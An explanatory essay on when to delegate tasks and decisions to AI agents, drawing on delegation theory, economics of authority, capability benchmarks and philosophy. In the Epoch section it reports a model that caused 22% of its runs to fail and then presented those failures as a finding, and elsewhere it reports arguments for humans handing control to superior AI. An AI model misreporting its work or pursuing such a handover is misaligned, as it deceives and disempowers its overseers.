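# When to Delegate Tasks and Decisions to Capable AI Models

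## Relying on an answer, delegating a task and handing over a decision

Delegating to an AI model means giving it a task together with some authority over how to do it. Most people first encountered large AI models as chat programs that answered questions. Many of these models now also run as AI agents, which use tools to edit files, send messages and make payments, sometimes for long stretches before a person checks on them. Deciding when to allow this is partly a question about error rates and partly an older question about authority. Economists have studied the question of authority in firms, where managers depend on subordinates who know more than they do, and computer scientists took it up in the 1990s for programs that cooperate with one another.

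### Three ways to book a trip

Suppose a woman has to be in Lisbon for a conference in May. She could ask an AI model which district is closest to the venue, look at a map and book a hotel. This is reliance, because she acts on the model's answer but makes the decision and the booking herself. If the answer is wrong, she can still catch the mistake before she pays.

She could instead give an AI agent her card details and tell it to book the Friday morning flight and a hotel under 150 euros a night within a kilometre of the venue. She has decided what should happen, and the agent carries it out. The agent may use the same model as the chat window, with the same skill, but it now has permission to act. For this reason, the analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities. Permission to act can change how quickly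 the consequences follow, how far they reach and whether they can be reversed, and it removes a chance to review the action first.

Or, after the conference, she could tell the agent that she has a free week and 2,000 euros, and ask it to pick a destination and book the trip. The agent then also decides what should be done. This is a judgment call, because Seville and Kraków are both defensible and neither is correct in the way a flight date is. An agent that never makes a booking mistake can still send her on a holiday she would not have chosen.

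There is no sharp line between delegating a task and handing over a decision, and the theory of delegation explains why. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) argued that computer science needed such a theory because its idea of an agent already contained the idea of acting on someone's behalf. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) restates the theory and defines a task as an action paired with the goal it should bring about. Whoever delegates a goal also delegates at least one action that leads to it, possibly one the delegator has never thought of. In "close" delegation, the delegator specifies everything and expects the agent only to carry it out. In "open" delegation, the delegator leaves part of the plan for the agent to decide.

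Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that some openness is unavoidable because the delegator rarely has the local and current knowledge that the plan requires. The Friday flight may sell out while she is asleep. Timing can be open too, since "rebook me if the connection looks too tight" leaves the agent to judge when a connection is too tight. An agent may also go beyond the request by adding an airport transfer, or change the method by booking a train. They see a drawback in this discretion even when the agent has no aims of its own, because an agent that is better at solving problems and choosing between alternatives is more likely to deliver something other than exactly what the delegator expected.

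### What delegation transfers, and what it leaves behind

In its simplest form, delegation transfers only work. *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* (Castelfranchi, 2009) describes a basic kind in which one party counts on another's action and builds it into her own plan, perhaps without the other knowing. A passenger who follows the crowd from the gate to passport control has delegated her navigation in this sense. Inside organisations, the delegator also empowers the other party, hands over resources and passes on some duty or responsibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses the word in this fuller sense for AI. Under this framework, someone must assign authority and responsibility as well as divide the job into sub-tasks, and with authority and responsibility comes accountability for the outcome.

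A traveller can give an agent authority to book a trip by typing in a card number, but responsibility is harder to hand over. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) formalises an old legal maxim, that he who acts through another has acted himself. Under its axiom SₓSᵧA → SₓA, if x is responsible for y's being responsible for bringing about A, then x is responsible for A. A companion theorem makes y responsible as well. On this account, delegation makes the delegate responsible without relieving the delegator. The axiom is a choice about how to assign responsibility, and Norman and Reed acknowledge a rival logic of action that cannot accept it. The case for it looks stronger for AI agents than for human ones, though, because nobody can usefully fine or dismiss a program. If the agent books the wrong week, the people left to answer for it are the traveller and perhaps the company that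 supplied the agent.

That division may be unfair to the traveller. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) warns that providers may keep more influence over their systems than they publicly acknowledge, while the people who operate those systems take a disproportionate share of the blame for failures.

The delegator also has to decide who checks the work. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, she can check it herself, assign the check to the same agent or a third party, or skip the check. This choice is often implicit. For example, a traveller who reads only the agent's message that everything went well has left the check to the agent.

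### The manager who signs

A person can have the final say over a decision without controlling it. The standard treatment of this point, the economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Suppose an analyst prepares investment proposals that a manager must approve. The manager has formal authority because she can reject any proposal. But if she has had no time to study the alternatives, she will normally approve what the analyst proposes, because overruling someone better informed risks a worse result. The analyst then has real authority without formal authority.

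In their model the manager learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the analyst does so with probability *e*. Her best project would earn her *B*. The analyst's favourite earns her, on average, only a fraction α of that, where α measures how far their interests agree. Leaving aside what her own research costs her, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The first term covers the cases in which she knows enough to choose for herself, and the second covers those in which she signs what the analyst proposes. With illustrative values of *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.9 and α = 0.7, she makes the choice herself 20% of the time and signs the analyst's proposal 72% of the time. In the remaining 8%, neither knows anything and nothing happens. Her expected gain is about 0.70*B*, compared with 0.20*B* if she refused to sign anything she had not worked out for herself. Rubber-stamping the analyst's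 proposals when she doesn't know enough to choose is therefore her best policy here, not a sign of laziness.

The model also implies that she will check less as the analyst improves, because her gain from learning a little more herself is proportional to 1 − α*e*. That factor is 0.65 with an analyst who finds the answer half the time and 0.37 with the 90% analyst. If the analyst is an AI model, greater capability gives even a perfectly rational manager less reason to check, so real authority shifts to the AI model while the organisation chart stays the same. According to Aghion and Tirole, overload and urgency have the same effect.

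Another part of the theory applies less well to AI models. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving subordinates formal authority is that people put in more effort when nobody can overrule them, but it isn't obvious that an AI model works harder when it has the final say.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also considers the vendor, whose training limits what the model will recommend. A firm can rewrite its prompts but cannot undo that training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, the stage at which a developer tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The tuned version was much less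 able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but Park had no pre-alignment versions of these models to compare and could only infer the cause.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes that approval is substantive only when the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Much current practice falls short. Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that several coding agents ask a person to approve a computer command when that person cannot realistically assess its consequences in the time available. Lumbroso doesn't object to quick approvals as such. A one-word yes can follow real deliberation if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them.

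### Capability and four conditions

Anyone deciding whether to delegate will first ask how good the model is. Four other properties of the situation also matter, and each can vary independently. Tomašev and colleagues, among others, give longer lists of task features, but these five properties are enough to begin with.

| Term | Meaning | Two cases that differ in this respect |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well a model performs a kind of task, usually given as an average success rate | One agent books the right flight 99 times in 100, another 80 times in 100 |
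| Stakes | How much someone loses if the task or decision goes wrong | The same agent books the same flight for a tourist and for a patient due in surgery the next morning |
| Reversibility | How far, how soon and at what cost someone can undo the effects | Two tickets cost the same, but the airline refunds only one of them |
| Observability | Whether the delegator can see what the agent did and tell whether it did it well | A wrong date shows on the confirmation; a cheaper fare that the agent passed over does not |
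| Contestability | Whether the people affected by a decision can challenge it and have it changed | Two employers' agents put staff on a 5 a.m. flight; only one employer hears complaints and rebooks |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Both employers in the example can see the 5 a.m. booking and could change it. The two cases differ in what the passenger, who is not the delegator, can do about it. Reversibility and stakes also vary independently in everyday work. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending it, which is irreversible, and the email may be trivial or ruinous in either case.

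### How people delegate now

The best large-scale evidence on how people divide decisions with an AI agent comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It also credited each decision to either the person or Claude.

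On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and only about 20% of the execution decisions. This is roughly the second way of booking a trip, where the person says what should happen and the agent works out how. But the agent still made about 30% of the planning decisions, which is a lot for a tool that people mostly use to carry out tasks. This fits Falcone and Castelfranchi's view that delegating a task always gives the agent some discretion.

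Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

More surprisingly, experts delegated more per instruction than novices did. A prompt led to about 12 actions in sessions that the classifier rated as expert, against five in novice sessions. "Expert" here means someone who knows the problem, not necessarily a programmer. An accountant who can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce would qualify. Sessions by novices reached verified success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For users rated intermediate or better, the rate was 28 to 33%, after adjusting for the kind and value of the work. The model was equally available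 to all of them, so its capability alone does not explain the gap. The gap probably exists partly because people who understand a problem can specify it better and notice sooner when the work goes wrong, but the adjustment can't rule out other differences between the groups.

Users also seem to supervise the tool differently as they gain experience with it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. Instead of routinely approving actions, they seem to intervene when something looks wrong.

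These figures need some care because Anthropic sells the tool, a model did the classifying, and nobody observed whether people went on to use the code. The sample also leaves out non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and in which people steer less, almost by definition. Anthropic's Economic Index for January 2026 found that just over half of conversations in the company's chat product were collaborative, while automated use still dominated the traffic that customers' own programs send to its models. A count of decisions also cannot fully separate formal from real authority. For example, a user who picks one of three plans has made a planning decision, even if Claude drew up all three.

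### Whether being good at a task is enough

In November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies argued in public about how much control people should hand to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some people at Anthropic argue that once AI has been shown to outdo every human at curing disease or averting disasters, people who insist on keeping control are being unreasonable, and perhaps doing wrong. They point to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once the statistics show that they are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, replied that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute such a surrender to him. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI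 governing society from AI completing a particular task from beginning to end.

That distinction is sound, but most of the hard cases, such as hiring an employee, approving a loan or choosing a treatment, lie somewhere between government and driving. The question in these cases is whether a model's being good at a task is enough reason to hand it over. The argument that it is enough is simple and strong: if the model errs less often than the person it replaces, keeping the person means accepting more errors. The opposing argument is that a success rate is an average over a kind of task, so it leaves out how much harm a particular failure would do, whether anyone would notice in time to undo it, and whether the person affected could object. For judgment calls, there may also be no agreement on what counts as success, and so no success rate to measure.

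## Choosing the best performer versus keeping some decisions human

The argument for giving a task to whoever does it best needs four premises:

1. Someone can measure who performs better at this kind of task.
2. The measurement holds for the cases the delegator actually has.
3. The better performer does best alone, without the weaker one helping or checking.
4. Only the quality of the results matters, not who produced them.

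If all four claims are true, the better performer should get the task. Psychologists and AI evaluators have tested the claims about measurement and about working alone. Philosophers who want humans to keep some decisions mostly reject the claim that only results matter, and their best arguments don't depend on the machine being bad at the job.

### From Fitts's list to Meehl's formulas

Engineers have long divided work between people and machines by comparing their performance. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) traces the idea to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what each did better. According to the list, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules and exercising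 judgment. Machines were better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, doing routine work, calculating and handling many things at once.

Fitts was comparing people with the machines of his day, and machines now do better at much of what he listed as human strengths. Judgment is the item on his list that people still argue about. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that people and machines are complementary rather than comparable, since anyone who can specify a function precisely enough to compare them can usually build a machine to perform it. On that view, machines will outperform people at every task that is easy to measure, and people will keep the work that nobody has managed to define.

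In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which trained professionals and simple formulas predicted the same things, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or how well a student would do. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the professionals or more accurate. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) compared the two across 136 studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6 to 16%. In the rest, they performed about equally well, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper. One likely reason for the formulas' advantage is that they weigh the same facts in the same way every time, which tired or distracted people don't do.

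Meehl also supplied the standard objection. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the professor broke his leg this morning. The colleague should overrule the formula. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that when clinicians are free to depart from a formula, their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Overriding a formula is justified when the exception is rare and unmistakable, but usually not when someone just has a general feeling that the case is different.

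People sometimes draw broader conclusions from this research than it supports. Each study needed an outcome that someone could check later, which excludes most judgment calls. Someone also has to decide what to do with a prediction. A parole board that accepts an estimate that a prisoner has a 30% chance of reoffending still has to decide whether that risk is too high.

### Whether people and AI do better together

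Many organisations avoid choosing between a person and an AI model by having them work together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

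The average covers large differences between tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when the task was to make a decision, and significantly greater gains when it was to create content. Combining a person with an AI led to gains when the person was better at the task alone, and to losses when the AI was. That makes sense if the person makes the final decision, because she has to know when to reject the AI's answer, and someone who is worse at the task is probably also worse at judging when to do that. It also means that as models improve, adding a person will make the result worse for more decisions. The share of such decisions is likely already higher than in these experiments, which predate today's models.

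Newer evidence from medicine points the other way. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and AI models made for over 2,100 written cases. Groups of several doctors and several models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because doctors and models made systematically different errors that cancelled out. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 80% when they all err on the same cases.

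The results may differ because the studies combined human and AI judgments in different ways. In a typical decision experiment, one person sees an AI recommendation and then accepts or rejects it. The medical study instead pooled diagnoses, so nobody had to make that choice. But it used vignettes rather than real patients, and few clinics can afford several doctors for each diagnosis.

A trial at Microsoft illustrates the more common arrangement. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the company's AI agent for sorting emails that employees had reported as suspicious. The 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails. Bono scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real attacks caught). Unaided analysts scored 0.53, while those who reviewed only the emails the agent had flagged scored 0.93.

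That is a very large improvement, but the agent alone would have scored 1.00 on those emails, since it had classified all 93 in the collection correctly. The analysts lost points by dismissing real alarms. Only 11 of the emails were malicious, though, far too few to show that the agent never errs, and in Microsoft's larger internal samples its precision and recall were closer to 80%. Bono therefore planted false verdicts and recalculated the results for an agent that good. The assisted analysts then scored 0.77, against 0.80 for such an agent alone. Their review removed some false alarms, which raised precision from 0.80 to 0.88, but it also let some attacks through, which lowered recall from 0.80 to 0.70.

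Whether that review was worth having depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, which the F1 score doesn't measure. Someone had to choose the trial's scoring, which gave analysts four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless one, on the grounds that misses are much more harmful.

### What capability scores say in late 2026

If the argument for the best performer is sound, a lot depends on how good the models are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was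 about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

METR also tested models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on these kinds of tasks too. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR tried only a few such tasks, so the results give little basis for predicting how fast models will improve.

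The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central figure literally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

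Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met that standard on any of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A delegator who used the index to choose between them would have missed this 17-point difference. The models did better against a lower standard, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

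A model that averages 65% or 82% may not be able to take over that share of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round, explains that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. The model may also earn its marks on the easier parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. However, Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the task set because a model now usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

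Other measures of real work also vary widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's own use of AI agents. The main result, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, also from the Center, reports that human judges rated Fable 5's work at least as good as the paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index first came out. The index includes architecture, animation and audio, where models have had less practice than in code.

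Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on METR's time horizons badly overstate what models do in practice. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon on internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. The comparison is rough, because Naam derives the METR-style figures indirectly from an index of benchmark scores, and because employees sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete as stated. Still, many of the tasks would have to be impossible to close a gap that large, so results on tidy, checkable tasks are poor evidence of how models will do on messy ones.

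### Why an average does not show which cases will fail

A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails about half the tasks of that length, so it does not work reliably for 27 hours. The horizon is much shorter at a stricter success threshold. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimates for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* the time a person would need, then

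log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*.

The two GPT-5 figures are enough to fix *a* and *b*. Extending the line gives a horizon of just under four minutes at 95% success and about half a minute at 99%. These are extrapolations rather than measurements, and they depend on the line being straight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Still, the extrapolations show that a 50% horizon implies little about work in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

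Even a success rate at the right threshold doesn't show which cases go wrong. Two AI agents that process expense claims might each be correct 90% of the time but fail on different kinds of cases. One fails at random, while the other handles every domestic claim correctly and fails on all foreign-currency claims, which make up a tenth of the total. A company that knows this can give the second agent the domestic claims and keep the rest. It can't predict which claims the first agent will get wrong, so it must check them all or accept the errors.

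OpenAI's figures show this kind of unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A manager who knew only the overall success rate of 46% would trust the agents too little with the checks and too much with the coding.

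Errors also differ in what they cost. If *q* is the chance of failure in a given case and *L* the loss when that case fails, the average expected loss is

mean(*q*) × mean(*L*) + cov(*q*, *L*).

An average success rate gives only mean(*q*). The covariance is positive when failures are concentrated in the expensive cases. Suppose a clerk gets 10 of 100 claims wrong, at a cost of 100 euros each, while an agent gets only the 5 largest wrong, at 500 euros each. The agent makes half as many errors, but its errors cost 2,500 euros in total, compared with 1,000 for the clerk's.

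None of this automatically favours people, whose performance is also measured in averages and whose individual mistakes are also hard to predict. A manager does usually have years of experience with how clerks fail, and ten clerks rarely make the same mistake, while ten copies of one model often will. Someone who believes in choosing the best performer can reasonably answer that these problems call for better measurement, such as scoring narrower kinds of task and weighting each error by how serious it is. The rule of choosing the best performer still works if it is applied to cases rather than whole jobs and the delegator has the data to tell the cases apart, but it can't justify a handover based on a higher average alone.

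### Moor on goals and values

In his 1979 article "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?", the Dartmouth College philosopher James Moor was open to computers making decisions. He thought a computer's competence at a given kind of decision was an empirical question, which people should answer by looking at its record and at how it reaches its results. His one exception was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first.

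One way to reconstruct the argument starts from the premise that competence is relative to a goal. If the aim is to save time, for example, a good route planner is one that saves time. People judge decisions by their basic goals, so no record of good decisions can show that a computer is competent to choose those goals. Showing that a machine makes fewer errors does not rebut this argument, because what counts as an error depends on a standard that someone else has set.

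One objection is that a machine might predict a person's values more accurately than she can. It could predict from everything she has written that she will regret taking the better-paid job. Such a machine would be useful, and Moor's argument gives her no reason to ignore it. But because the prediction is about her own values, it is wrong if she still disagrees after thinking it over. Whether she could rationally let the machine decide anyway depends on how far she trusts its aims, and formal results on trust and shared values make this dependence precise.

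A harder objection to answer is that goals and means are difficult to separate. The four-to-one scoring in Microsoft's phishing trial was a technical setting, but it was also a small value judgment about how much staff time a given amount of protection justifies. Loan models and parole formulas contain similar settings. If Moor's exception covers all of them, almost no automated decision is permissible, but if it covers only grand questions about life's goals, it lets machines make many choices that people would want to make themselves. A workable compromise is for people to set the weights and for machines to apply them. This keeps the convincing part of Moor's position, but it requires someone to recognize which settings involve value judgments.

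### Weizenbaum on wisdom and respect

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not take over certain human functions, such as those of a judge or a therapist, even if they could perform them. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy.

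Part of Weizenbaum's argument was that people should not give computers work that demands wisdom. He thought people understand one another because they have bodies, grew up in families and know that they will die, and that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to those concerns. This argument is weak when the machine performs better than people do. If wisdom affects the results, then better results are evidence that the machine has enough of it or can do without it. It is unclear what a defendant or a patient would gain from wisdom that never affected the results.

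His other argument was that using a program as a therapist or judge is disrespectful, however accurate the program is, because people in those roles owe the other person some understanding. Reducing errors doesn't answer this objection, but it has to be weighed against other considerations. Someone who spends two extra years in prison because of a judge's mistake might well have preferred a more accurate program, even if being judged by one is disrespectful.

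The respect argument also rests on what is owed to the person affected, and that person can waive it. Someone who would rather talk to a program at three in the morning than wait six weeks for a therapist wrongs nobody. But a defendant usually can't choose whether a person or a program decides the case. That suggests a right to have a person decide, or at least to appeal to one, more than it suggests a ban on using AI.

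### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued, roughly, that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about its behaviour and can control it. Machines that learn from experience change their behaviour in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control. So neither of them is responsible for what such a machine does, and the machine can't be responsible either. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

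Critics usually attack the requirement of control, since ordinary practice already holds people responsible for things they can't predict in detail. Dog owners pay when their dogs bite someone, and employers answer for what their employees do at work. Norman and Reed's axiom that delegating never relieves the delegator of responsibility closes the gap by definition. A law could do much the same by naming in advance who pays. Matthias could reply that this settles compensation but not blame, because making someone pay for a harm does not show that she did anything wrong. That seems right, and the distinction will matter to some victims.

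Suppose doctors in a hospital misdiagnose 50 patients in every 1,000 and answer for each mistake, while a learning machine would misdiagnose 20 with nobody to blame. Anyone who prefers the doctors because of this responsibility gap must think that having someone to blame for 50 errors is worth 30 additional ones, and few patients would agree. Accountability also has practical value, since people who must answer for errors have a reason to prevent them, but the error rates in this example already include that effect. John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a gap is sometimes welcome, because it spares people the blame for choices in which every option is terrible. The responsibility gap is a good reason to name who answers for an AI agent before using it, but it doesn't justify keeping the task human forever.

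### What people want to keep

People may also keep a task simply because they want to do it. As Lubars and Tan point out, an aspiring writer gets little satisfaction from a machine's novel, however good the machine is. Writing the novel is part of what the writer wants, so ranking by quality of output is the wrong way to decide who should write it.

In a survey, about a thousand US crowdworkers each considered one of 100 tasks and chose among four arrangements, from no AI to full automation. The most popular choice was for the person to lead and the AI to assist, and the average answer did not favour full automation for any of the tasks. Respondents disagreed a great deal about particular tasks. When they imagined doing the task themselves, agreement was barely above chance, and cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most contentious tasks.

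The survey may support keeping decisions human less strongly than it appears to. Trust in the AI, including trust in its ability, correlated with willingness to delegate more strongly than anything else measured. Some of the respondents' reluctance was probably doubt that the AI of 2019 could do the job, and that doubt should fade as AI improves. People were also less willing to delegate tasks that call for social skills or creativity, which could reflect the same doubt or something closer to Weizenbaum's objection.

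### The dispute of November 2026

These old arguments came up again, mostly without attribution, when AI companies quarreled publicly in November 2026. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought people should give up control once AI outdoes them. That view applies the best-performer argument to a whole society. Sam Altman of OpenAI joined Meta's Alexandr Wang in publicly supporting keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

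The leaders of all three companies publicly favour human control. The reported disagreement is about whether good enough performance could ever justify giving it up. The employees' comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone agrees on what a car should avoid and on how to count crashes. Societies disagree about what government is for, so they have no comparable measure of how well it performs. Moor's argument applies fully to a machine that would decide the purpose of government for them.

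Amodei's distinction between governing society and completing a task roughly matches Moor's between goals and means, and the boundary is similarly unclear. An AI agent that decides one disability benefit claim is completing a task, but if it decides all of them and settles unclear cases the same way each time, it is also making policy, even though no one asked it to govern.

The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the firmest position of the month on 30 November, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, also warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

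"Always" rules out a handover however good the machines become. That is defensible on Moor's grounds for a society's basic goals, but it is defensible for every decision only if respect or responsibility outweighs the errors people would go on making. It is hard to see how that could hold for reading X-rays, for example. "Control" also needs a definition, because a minister who signs whatever a better-informed system proposes keeps only formal authority over the decision.

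## When a rational person would let another agent decide

A minister who signs whatever a better-informed system proposes may be behaving sensibly. She can use decision theory to work out when this is so, based only on what she believes and wants. The basic tool is expected value, which is the sum of the payoffs in each possible situation, each multiplied by the probability of that situation. A bet that pays 10 euros with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 3 euros. A rational person lets another agent, whether a person or a program, make a choice when she expects the agent's pick to be worth at least as much to her as her own.

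### When both want the same thing

A decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff in every state the world might be in. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract example with two states, which can be illustrated with a rail strike. A traveller must book either a coach or a train for Friday, and she thinks there is a 50% chance of a strike. The coach is worth 1 to her if there is a strike and −1 if there isn't, and the train's payoffs are the reverse. Either booking has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so 0 is the best expected value she can get by deciding alone.

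Now suppose she can ask an agent that follows the negotiations to book for her. If a strike is coming, the agent will be 80% sure of it, and if not, it will be 90% sure that the trains will run. She doesn't know which of these opinions it holds. If it expects a strike, it values the coach at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the train at −0.6, so it books the coach. If it expects the trains to run, it values the train at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the coach at −0.8, so it books the train. It makes the right booking in both states, so delegating is worth 1 to her.

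In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) asked when someone should be willing to do this for every decision problem, which they compare to granting power of attorney. The condition they found is total trust. She totally trusts the agent if, for any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, learning that the agent's estimate of *X* is at least *t* would make her own estimate at least *t* too:

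E(*X* | the agent's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

A proof shows that a rational person should be willing to delegate every decision problem to an agent that shares her values if and only if she totally trusts it.

One half of the proof, that delegating every problem requires total trust, is easy. Suppose total trust fails for used cars because she expects a car to be worth only 4,000 euros when the agent values it at 5,000 or more. If the choice is between the car and slightly less than 5,000 euros in cash, the agent will take the car whenever it values the car at 5,000 or more, but in those cases she would prefer the cash. She does better by always taking the cash herself, so she shouldn't delegate this choice. The other half, that total trust is enough for every problem, is harder to prove.

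A person can have total trust in an agent without copying its opinions. If the traveller learned that the agent was 80% sure of a strike, she should become certain of one, because the agent is 80% sure only when a strike is coming. Older theories of deference required copying, and they fail for experts who aren't sure they deserve deference.

Total trust is still very demanding because it covers every quantity. Dorst and colleagues also showed that it amounts to expecting the agent's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, so a better average score isn't enough. They distinguish this global deference from the local kind people normally practise, such as relying on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

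### When the agent wants something else

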